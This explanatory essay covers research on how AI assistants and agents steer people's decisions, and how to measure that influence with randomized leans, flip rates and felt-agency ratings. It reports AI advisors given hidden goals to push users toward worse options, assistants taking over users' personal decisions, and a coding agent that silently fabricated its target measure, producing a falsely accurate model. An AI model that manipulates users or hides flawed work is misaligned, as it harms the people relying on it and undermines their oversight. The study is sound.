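People usually feel less ownership of a text when an assistant has supplied part of it, but a researcher can't tell from that feeling whether they would have written or decided something else on their own. To find out, the researcher can change which option the assistant favours and see whether users' choices change too.

### The flip rate

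The researcher picks a decision with two options, A and B, and tosses a coin for each user to set the assistant's *lean*, the option it will favour. The *flip rate* is the share of users who choose A when the assistant leans to A, minus the share who choose A when it leans to B:

flip rate = P(A | lean A) − P(A | lean B).

If users choose the option the assistant leans toward 86% of the time, whichever option that is, then 86% choose A when it leans toward A and 14% choose A when it leans toward B. The flip rate is the difference, 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. It would be 0 if the lean made no difference and 100 if the lean determined every choice.

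The figure of 86% overstates the assistant's influence, because users who ignore the assistant will still match its lean half the time when a coin flip sets that lean. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the assistant recommends, then 72% of users would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way, and 28% would have chosen the same. Half of that 28% happen to get an assistant that leans their way, which brings total agreement to 72 + 14 = 86%. If some users do the opposite, they offset some of the followers in that total, so more than 72% of choices depended on the lean.

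Unless researchers randomize which option the assistant favors, the share of users who agree with it is weak evidence of its influence. If an assistant always recommends declining dinner invitations and 86% of its users decline, those users may have already wanted to stay home.

The flip rate can distinguish between groups of people like the two women in the invitation example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who have already made up their minds, 12% accept when the assistant leans towards accepting and 8% accept when it leans towards declining. Their flip rate is 4 points. Among people who only ask "What should I say to this?", the shares are 70% and 25%, so the flip rate is 45 points. Both groups might agree equally strongly that they decided for themselves.

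You can't tell from the flip rate which individuals the assistant swayed, because each person decides under only one lean. A precise estimate also requires a reasonable number of people. With 25 users per lean, a flip rate of 72 points has a margin of error of about 19 points.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial that tested this assumption. They recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed.

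The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't said how to measure this.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. To reach an estimate, they had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, separately for each analyst and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise the issue when the analysis reached it and to make the strongest honest case for its side. The agent was told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence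 clearly contradicted its side.

The table shows how often the analysts went with the lean. The percentages come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press.

| Decision | Options | Followed the lean |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
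| How to compare farms | Changes after joining the service, or levels with a statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that had joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

The average is 86% and the flip rate is 72 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. The interval accounts for each analyst having made four of the 200 decisions, since someone who trusts the agent once may well do so again. If all the decisions had been independent, the interval would have been slightly narrower, about 10 points either way.

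Most analysts had not stated a preference when the agent gave its opinion. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already taken a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before asking the agent to carry it out. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst told it to go ahead with its own recommendation.

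The final recommendation seems to have depended less on the agent. When the agent leaned towards rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it leaned against. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found a difference of 23 points (p = 0.11). Neither result is statistically significant, but 50 people are too few to rule out a large effect. For the recommendation, the 95% interval for the difference in raw shares is roughly −9 to +45 points.

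The agent had also already influenced the recommendation through the estimate. Each of the four earlier choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. The leans on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so the 82% figure is tentative. But an evaluator who measured only the direct effect on the last decision would have missed much of the agent's influence.

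### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This figure and the 86% concern different decisions, so comparing them doesn't establish a large illusion of agency. The analysts were rating the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was small or at least uncertain. An analyst who let the agent choose the measure and the method, but compared the estimate with the board's threshold herself, had some reason to call the recommendation her own. To show that people misjudge the agent's influence, a researcher would need ownership ratings for the four choices it clearly influenced.

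The analysts also had to explain each decision without looking back at the chat. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These answers don't show that the other 85% were unaware of the agent's influence or wanted to hide it. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who finds an argument convincing can answer by giving the argument. It didn't ask where their reasons came from, as a source-memory test would. Some of the arguments may be standard ones that an analyst could have thought of alone, although that can't easily explain the nearly identical wording. Either way, a reader of the analysts' explanations couldn't have told how much the agent had contributed.

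Confidence ratings wouldn't have revealed the influence either. Analysts rated their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (enough to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the lean on all four choices averaged 71, compared with 73 for those who had gone against it at least once.

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Graders who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious errors in 6 of these 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked. Because the group is so small, the true error rate for analysts like these could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The agent probably prevented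 errors, but this comparison can't show how many. Eleven people are also too few to show which options analysts would normally pick without help.

Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) sets out several of the trial's other limits. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Herdagdelen's team registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with so few participants, the trial could have detected only a very large difference between, say, veterans and beginners.

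The trial also differs from ordinary use because the agent was told to argue for one side. But agents seem to favour some options even without instructions. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Its influence on real users may therefore be weaker than in the trial but push nearly all of them in the same direction. An evaluator can't measure that influence by watching ordinary use, because there would be too few users whose agent favoured something else to compare them with.

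### Autocomplete with an opinion

Writing assistants can also change what people think about a subject. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an online experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. The others used an autocomplete system based on GPT-3, now a very old model, which the researchers had set up to suggest arguments that social media is either good or bad.

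People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good for society as people who wrote alone. An assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. People may just have accepted whatever text was convenient, so the researchers also surveyed their views afterwards and found that these had moved towards the assistant's opinion too.

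Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since run two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Attitudes changed less among participants who read similar suggestions as ordinary text instead of getting them while they wrote. Reading the arguments therefore doesn't fully explain the change, and it may matter that people had made the assistant's words part of their own text.

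The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the change in attitude. People who are warned learn that the suggestions are one-sided but don't see the opposing arguments, so showing them those arguments might work better. A notice that an assistant may be biased is not evidence that users can resist the bias.

### Bad advice that seemed helpful

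Both options in the analysts' trial were defensible, whereas Sabour, Liu and colleagues had AI advisors promote options that were worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the experiment, which appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. The 233 participants rated options for financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. They then discussed the decision with an AI advisor for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

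Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. A neutral advisor had no hidden goal. A second advisor was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another and none for the best. A third had the same goal and a set of known influence tactics.

The two misaligned advisors raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The influence tactics didn't reliably add to the effect. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 72-point flip rate, because they were measured against a neutral advisor rather than one that leaned the opposite way. If an advisor leaning toward A and one leaning toward B each moved 30% of users away from a neutral starting point, the flip rate would be 60 points.

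The next table shows how many participants called each advisor helpful.

| Advisor | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Two misaligned advisors | 86.8% and 78.9% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

The ratings were somewhat sensitive to the kind of advisor, and some participants said without being asked that the advisor might have ulterior motives. But one misaligned advisor was rated about as highly on financial decisions as the neutral one was on emotional decisions, so an evaluator who saw only a rating of 87% couldn't have told which kind of advisor received it.

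Sabour and colleagues measured helpfulness, not felt agency. People can find an advisor helpful and still feel pushed by it, or feel in full control while getting no help. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful when they have to pay for the fitness tracker. The experiment is most useful as a warning about satisfaction surveys, which companies often have before they have any measure of agency.

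### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Experiments rarely show how often people hand over decisions that matter to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Because transcripts seldom show what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

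Some of the clearest examples are people who asked an assistant to run their romantic correspondence. Like the woman who asked what to say about the dinner, they asked "what should I say", but they did so 50 or 100 times in one conversation. The assistant wrote complete messages and told them when to send them, and many people seemed to send these with little or no change.

Such cases are rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Signs that someone had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. Some people sent a message that the assistant had written and then came back with regrets such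 as "it wasn't me". The 0.018% figure is probably an underestimate, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the assistant.

The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is an easy test to pass because, on the four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The percentages are therefore best read as rough indications.

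Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. A company that chose between assistants by their ratings might therefore pick the one that takes over more decisions. The finding doesn't prove that people like being disempowered, since only some users leave ratings, and a lonely or distressed person may be especially grateful for a definite answer. A thumbs up also doesn't measure how much control users felt they had, because someone who wanted the assistant to decide may approve of the conversation while knowing that it did.

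### Why people don't notice

Psychologists knew long before AI assistants that people can misjudge what determined their choices. In the original choice blindness experiment, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and no more than about a quarter even counting those who later said they had noticed something. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had. People can therefore give sincere reasons for a choice they didn't make, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that they had those reasons when they chose.

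Choice blindness probably doesn't explain the analysts' answers, since they remembered most of their decisions correctly. *Forcing*, a magician's technique for steering someone to a particular card, is a closer comparison because the person still makes the choice. In a 2015 study by Olson and colleagues, a magician flipped through a deck, letting one card show slightly longer than the rest, and asked people to pick a card they saw. People picked that card 98% of the time, but only 9% noticed the influence.

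Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, argues that a magician's forcing works because it leaves most of the usual signs of choosing intact. The spectator sees several cards, picks one and could have named another. Toida also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". The first two can be true when the third is false. Similarly, an analyst working with an agent knows that there are two options and types the instruction herself, so she can truthfully say that she decided. Unlike a magician, who hides the influence, the agent stated its opinion openly. The analysts could see which option it favoured, but not that it would have argued just as well for the other.

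The *illusion of control* shows that choosing can matter to people even when it has no effect on the result. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Some may have grown fond of the ticket they picked, so the price isn't a pure measure of felt control. But the experiment suggests that an assistant could make people feel more in control by offering three versions of a reply to an invitation, even if all three accept it.

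Expertise doesn't necessarily help people notice influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

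Cornelißen thinks something similar happened with the analysts, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before they had taken one. The agent's stated side may have served as an *anchor*, a first suggestion from which people move too little. But the agent also gave arguments, and a listing price comes without any. A trial in which the agent named an option without arguing for it could show how much the arguments mattered.

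### Whether following good reasons is a loss of agency

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that the analysts lost any agency. If a colleague points out that yield per hectare leaves out costs, and an analyst changes her measure because she agrees, she has used her judgment. It would be odd to say that she would have had more agency if she had ignored a good argument. Toida makes a version of this point, and so do Sharma and colleagues. Toida notes that defaults, other people and the order of options influence almost every choice, so if influence alone removed agency, hardly anyone would have any. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting exactly in line with her own values.

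Every analyst had the same data and the same possible arguments for each option. The coin changed only which arguments the agent presented, yet analysts mostly chose the option they heard the case for. If they had compared the reasons on both sides and followed the better ones, the coin should have made little difference. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might disagree, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

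I think a high flip rate can be harmless when two options are about equally good. There is little point in spending half an hour on a toss-up, and a person who doesn't care which restaurant she goes to loses nothing by letting a friend decide. But the analysts' four choices could decide whether the estimate passed the board's threshold, and the cooperative wanted their judgment. An analyst who thinks a choice is a toss-up can say so and report what the other option would have shown. The board will think she weighed both options if she defends her choice with an argument she has heard from only one side.

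The problem grows when many people use the same agent. If ten analysts reach the same conclusion and their agents all favor it, the board may be getting one opinion repeated rather than ten independent judgments, even though each analyst could have had a good reason for the conclusion.

The objection therefore shows that we shouldn't treat 72 points as the amount of agency the analysts lost, but it doesn't show that they kept their agency. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. One test would be to have the agent present the best case for both options and then say which it prefers. If the flip rate fell close to zero, the one-sided arguments had probably caused most of the flips. If it stayed high, people were deferring to the agent's verdict.

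The objection hardly applies to Sabour's advisors, because they promoted options that were worse by the user's own standards. Users may have followed reasons there too, but those reasons were not good.

### Three possible criteria

Evaluators need a way to decide which influence counts against an assistant. The flip rate measures whether the choice depended on the lean. Evaluators could also ask whether users can explain and refuse what the assistant proposed, or whether they still endorse the choice after learning about the lean.

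| Criterion | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the lean | Assign leans at random and calculate the flip rate | Counts harmless toss-ups and good persuasion |
| Ability to explain and refuse | Ask for the case for and against; count how often users overrule the assistant | Users can repeat the assistant's reasons, or never think of refusing |
| Endorsement after disclosure | Reveal the lean, give the case for the other option and let users revise | People tend to stand by what they have already done |

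Most of the analysts would have passed a test that only required them to explain their choices, because the agent had supplied the explanations. A harder test is to have them argue for the option they rejected, which they should be able to do if they weighed both sides but may struggle with if they heard only one. The ability to refuse is necessary for agency but is weak evidence of it. All the analysts could have overruled the agent at any time, and a few did, but they also had that ability in the 39% of decisions where they never asked about an alternative.

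Endorsement after disclosure comes closest to measuring whether the choice fits the person's own goals. The evaluator can recalculate the flip rate after users have had a chance to revise. If it fell from 72 to 30 points, to use invented numbers, then many people didn't stand by their choice once they knew that a coin toss had determined the advice and had read the other side's arguments. The remaining 30 points are harder to interpret, because some people may have found the original argument better and others may not have wanted to redo an hour's work.

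A change of mind after disclosure is much stronger evidence about the assistant's influence than the lack of one. People in the choice blindness experiment endorsed faces they hadn't chosen, and Williams-Ceci's participants kept their new attitudes after learning about the bias. But when someone sends a message and later writes "it wasn't me", there is good reason to think the assistant replaced her judgment in that message.

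I would start with the flip rate, since it's the only one of the three that doesn't depend on what users say or how hard they try to be consistent. If it's close to zero, that particular lean changes few people's decisions, and the other two tests are less necessary. If it's high, disclosure can help separate influence that users accept from influence they reject. How high a flip rate is acceptable should depend on the decision. A rate of 50 points is fine for choosing between "Best wishes" and "Kind regards", but not for deciding whether to leave a partner.

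### Real control with little feeling of it

People can also have more control than they feel. Someone who specifies every point of a letter and rejects four drafts may still say that the machine wrote it. The Japanese email users who gave low agency ratings after answering an assistant's questions may be another example. An evaluator who relied on such ratings would count them against the assistant, perhaps wrongly.

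A low flip rate is not enough to show that such users are in control. Suppose an assistant always books the cheapest flight and ignores any other wish. Its lean never changes the result, but neither does the user. The evaluator also has to vary what users want, for example by asking half of them to arrive early and half to avoid a connection, and then calculate

dependence on the user = P(A | user wants A) − P(A | user wants B).

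In another invented example, this difference is 90 points, the flip rate is 4 points, and users rate their control at 3 out of 7. The result follows the users' goals and hardly depends on the assistant's preferences, so users did influence it despite their low rating. They may have given that rating because the assistant did the typing, or because they didn't see how it used their instructions. They may also have lacked control over something the test left out, such as the tone of the message.

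The low rating could still matter, because people who feel that a letter isn't theirs may check it less carefully and so lose some actual control over it. Showing them which of their decisions shaped the draft might help.

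## How to combine the measures in one evaluation

A flip rate measures how often an assistant changed people's decisions, and a rating of felt control measures how much control they felt they had. Neither measure can replace the other, but one evaluation can collect both from the same users. Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants that help employees answer email, and wants those employees to keep making their own decisions. Each participant in the test gets the same request to take on an extra project and has to accept or decline.

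### The claim, the level and the measures

The evaluator should first write down a claim that the results could contradict. "Users stay in control" is too vague. Two claims that are specific enough are "The assistant's preference changes no more than one answer in ten" and "Employees feel that they decided as much as when they write alone". An assistant can satisfy either claim and fail the other, so the evaluator has to test them separately.

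The test should use a decision that somebody wants humans to make. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans, and any cases where an agent made one anyway. But a formal approval doesn't show who made the decision, because a manager can approve whatever an agent suggests without exercising much judgment.

The claim being tested determines which level of agency to measure, and therefore which measures to use. Accepting a project is a decision, so the company needs a flip rate and a rating of whether users felt that they decided. If it wanted to know whether employees feel the email is their own work, it would need ownership questions instead. To test whether they remember what the assistant contributed, it would need a source-memory test.

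Intentional binding is worth including only if the claim concerns a quick, repeated action and its effect, such as pressing Tab and seeing a phrase appear. The delay, sound and movement should be the same for both assistants, and the binding test should have its own session. For the project request, the evaluator should leave binding out and use participants' time for a second decision.

### Comparison groups and the lean

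Three comparison groups are useful. One writes without help, to show how many people would accept the project anyway and how much control they feel when they work alone. Another uses the other assistant, to show which product steers people more. A third could get advice from a colleague by chat. If the colleague's flip rate is 55 points and the assistant's is 60, the assistant influences people about as much as an ordinary adviser, though the company may still think that is too much.

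Some rating items don't make sense for every group. Someone who wrote alone can say whether she decided to accept the text, but not whether she could get the assistant to write what she wanted.

A coin toss then sets the lean of each assistant, and of the human adviser, for each user. The evaluator also has to check that the assistant followed its instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that an AI agent challenged people in about 1% of its turns, whether its prompt asked for challenges or never mentioned them. If an assistant similarly ignored its assigned lean, a flip rate near zero would show only that it hadn't argued for anything. Someone who doesn't know the assigned leans can check for this by reading a sample of the conversations and guessing the lean in each.

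Some decisions, such as how to invest a pension, have more than two options. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) randomised which AI model's recommendation people received for that decision. On average, they moved about 37% of the way from their original portfolio to the recommended one, and 0.1% of the way towards the one the other model recommended, which they hadn't received. An evaluator can calculate both figures to check whether people followed the specific advice they received. If they had just been adjusting their investments in a direction that both models favoured, they should have moved towards both portfolios.

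### What happens in a session

A participant with an assistant would go through these steps:

1. She answers questions about her experience with such decisions and her trust in AI.
2. She reads the request. Half of the participants also note how they would answer, but the others don't, because writing down a preference may make people stick to it.
3. She writes and sends her reply while the software logs every prompt, draft, edit and rejected suggestion.
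4. She rates her felt control.
5. The evaluator tells her which answer the assistant favoured and that a coin toss determined this, and gives her the best case for the other answer.
6. She can change her answer, and she rates her control again.

Some participants should skip the fifth step and just get a chance to reconsider, since a few people will change their minds whenever someone asks if they are sure. Comparing them with the other participants shows how much difference the disclosure made.

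When reading the log, the evaluator should count edits that change the answer, or its conditions, separately from edits that change only the wording. An employee who rewrites forty words of a draft may never have questioned whether to accept the project. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) inspected an agent's code, ran tests and sent follow-up prompts, but this activity didn't show whether they had examined the assumptions that mattered. The researchers had planted a defect in the code, so they counted only actions that produced evidence relevant to it.

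Ratings collected before disclosure can miss influence even when users are sceptical. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful, and suggests showing people afterwards what had influenced them. An evaluator who randomises the assistant's lean can show what influenced users as a group, but not what influenced any single user.

Before anyone takes part, the evaluator should write down the main outcome, the highest acceptable flip rate and the rules for excluding data. Those rules should keep users who ignored the assistant. The lean may affect who ignores the assistant, so dropping these users could make the two groups differ in more than the lean. It would also hide that many users were able to do without the assistant. The plan should also state what each possible result would mean, including one in which felt control and the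 flip rate support opposite conclusions.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, 200 employees use assistant A and 200 use assistant B. Each assistant leans towards accepting for 100 of its users and towards declining for the other 100.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average felt control (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Accepted when it leaned towards accepting | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
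| Accepted when it leaned towards declining | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Followed the lean | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Flip rate | 80 − 20 = 60 points | 60 − 40 = 20 points |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who accept under each lean, and *n* is the number of users per lean, the 95% margin of error for a flip rate is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For A, this gives 1.96 × √(0.16/100 + 0.16/100) = 0.11, or 11 points. For B, it gives 1.96 × √(0.24/100 + 0.24/100) = 0.14, or 14 points. The flip rates differ by 40 points, with a margin of √(11² + 14²), or about 18 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

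The 0.7 difference in ratings is also too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 0.25 if the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.3. A company that looked only at the ratings would choose A with some confidence, even though A's preference changed the answers of about three times as many people. Users couldn't report this effect in their ratings because each of them saw only one lean and couldn't know what they would have done under the other.

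The company shouldn't choose B yet either. If B argued for its assigned side in only half of its conversations and had no influence in the rest, its flip rate in the conversations where it argued would be 20 / 0.5 = 40 points. B may also have written such poor drafts that people ignored them, so the company should compare the quality of the replies and the time they took.

Comparison with the group without help shows whether an assistant influences people more in one direction than the other, which the flip rates can't show. Suppose 60% of that group accept the project. A then raised acceptance by 20 points when it leaned towards accepting and lowered it by 40 points when it leaned towards declining. B made no overall difference when it leaned towards accepting and lowered acceptance by 20 points when it leaned towards declining. Both assistants therefore changed the acceptance rate more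 when they leaned towards declining.

The case against A would be stronger if its flip rate fell sharply after disclosure, and weaker if it hardly changed.

With 100 users per lean, the company can reliably detect a 40-point difference between two flip rates, but not a difference of 10 or 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, it may need about 200 users per lean, or 400 per assistant.

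### The four combinations

The company should keep the ratings and the flip rates separate, because in a combined score a pleasant interface could offset a strong influence on decisions. The table shows how to interpret the two together. Actual agency counts as high only if the flip rate is low and the result changes when users want something different.

| Felt agency | Actual agency | What it suggests | What to check next |
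|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Users determine the result and feel that they do | Whether this also holds for harder decisions and after months of use |
| High | Low | Users don't notice the influence, or notice it and still feel free | Whether they keep their answers after disclosure and can argue for the other option |
| Low | High | The result follows users' wishes, but they can't see how, or they did little of the writing | Which rating item is low, and whether it rises when users see how their instructions shaped the draft |
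| Low | Low | Users feel that the assistant took over, and it did | Whether they wanted to hand over the decision, and what stopped them from refusing |

"High" and "low" need a reference point, such as the ratings of people who wrote alone and the highest flip rate the plan allows. In the example, A comes closest to the second row. B is harder to place because its rating of 4.9 is lower than A's but above the middle of the scale.

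The table describes groups, and people within a group can differ widely. If half of A's users had already made up their minds and the other half had no opinion, the flip rate might be 30 points in the first half and 90 in the second, for an average of 60. The evaluator can check for such a difference among the participants who noted their answer before they got help.

### Controls that change nothing

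A company that measures felt agency will probably try to increase it, and the easiest way may be to add controls that do nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites a study in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had settings for prioritising posts, even though the settings had no effect. Game players have also reported more immersion after researchers falsely told them that an AI system was adapting the game. These findings are about satisfaction and immersion rather than felt agency, but the writers who praised Carrera's useless tone and creativity settings described them as a form of control.

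A team can mislead users in this way without intending to. If it tests ten designs and keeps the one with the highest ratings, it may choose a slider that feels good to move but doesn't work, instead of a less attractive one that does. Users' approval is no safer a target, because Anthropic found that people tended to view potentially disempowering conversations with Claude favourably.

An evaluator can estimate the placebo effect by giving one group no settings, a second group settings that do nothing, and a third group settings that work. Suppose the groups' average ratings of felt control are 4.5, 5.1 and 5.3. The working settings then raised felt control by 0.8 points, but 0.6 of that came from merely having settings. The working settings may still be worth keeping if they help people get the reply they want. To test that, the evaluator can ask half of each group to get a formal reply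 from the assistant and the other half to get a friendly one, then have strangers judge which replies are which. Afterwards, the evaluator should tell participants who had the dummy settings that those settings did nothing.

### Showing users what the agent decided

A better way to involve people is to show them decisions they can still change. An agent makes many of these without asking, because no prompt covers everything. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with Sidecar, a chat panel next to a working agent. Sidecar lists choices the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a potluck dinner needs. It also suggests ideas and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

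Sixteen people made small web tools or short videos, once with Sidecar and once without. The table shows their median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. People also spent less of their waiting time in other browser tabs (13%, compared with 35%). But Sidecar combined several features, so the experiment can't show how much the list of decisions contributed, and five participants attributed their engagement partly to novelty.

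Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people deferred less to the agent. Sidecar's suggestions also come from an AI model, so they could steer people too. Participants opened 45 of the 112 decisions and ideas Sidecar offered, and some of their next instructions to the agent came from options they had clicked. An evaluator should randomise what such a panel favours, as well as what the agent favours.

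Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured deference in *Agentic Path Maps*. The 48 participants in their University of Washington experiment knew some statistics but weren't expert analysts. They estimated the answers to two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. For one question, they then saw a single AI-generated analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the lowest or highest from nine defensible analyses. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses, with the choices behind each. Afterwards they gave a new estimate.

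The researchers calculated how far people had moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

If a person's estimate is 0 before she sees a result of 10 and 6 afterward, she has given the result a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average (credible interval 0.15 to 0.41), which would make her final estimate 3.2 instead of 6.

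Participants spent 138 seconds longer reviewing several analyses than reviewing one. On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. They may also have put in slightly more of the effort that helps people learn, but the difference was 0.18 points and could easily be due to chance. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, so a short list may be enough, but the comparison was too small to settle this.

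The experiment shows that people rely less on an extreme result when they see that other defensible analyses give different results. The effect would probably be smaller for a typical result, because the other analyses would give people less reason to doubt it. The researchers departed from their registered plan by removing weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, after some participants gave very unlikely estimates. An evaluator who uses this measure should set such limits beforehand.

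When the researchers asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 participants named a particular variable or statistical model to try. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people considered other options just because they were free to ask for them. Five participants said that seeing the alternatives gave them more agency, but the researchers didn't ask participants to rate how much control they felt.

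Showing people more information can speed up their review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of what an agent had done and assumed. People reviewed the agent's work slightly faster (by 0.29 standard deviations) and were more confident in their answers (by 0.56). Showing the agent's own path more clearly may save reading time, whereas showing other paths gives people more to think about.

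Some evidence suggests that involving people could make them defer more. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) said they delegated more to agents when they could see that the agents' decisions were relevant. One said that when the agent set out the options with reasons, they took its top recommendation 80% of the time. That may be sensible if the recommendations were good, but it resembles the behaviour of assistant A's users.

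Asking people questions before the work starts may have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions spent 23% less time reviewing its response, and they didn't take longer when the response broke one of their requirements. They may have needed less time because they already knew what they wanted, or they may have trusted the response more because they had helped specify it.

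All eight people who tried the system built by Wang and Pushkarna said its clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. But one said that after choosing from the system's options at every step, they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. A company that adds such questions should therefore compare flip rates with and without them.

### Experts, novices and delegation

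Users' expertise may affect both how much they delegate and how well they can describe their delegation afterwards. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while they worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As stated in the instructions, the data didn't show who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute for that information.

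Without intervention, the agent tended to make up a measure of who had left from the same data it then used to predict it. The model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but it was only recovering the agent's made-up rule. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this error, and none of the 11 noticed.

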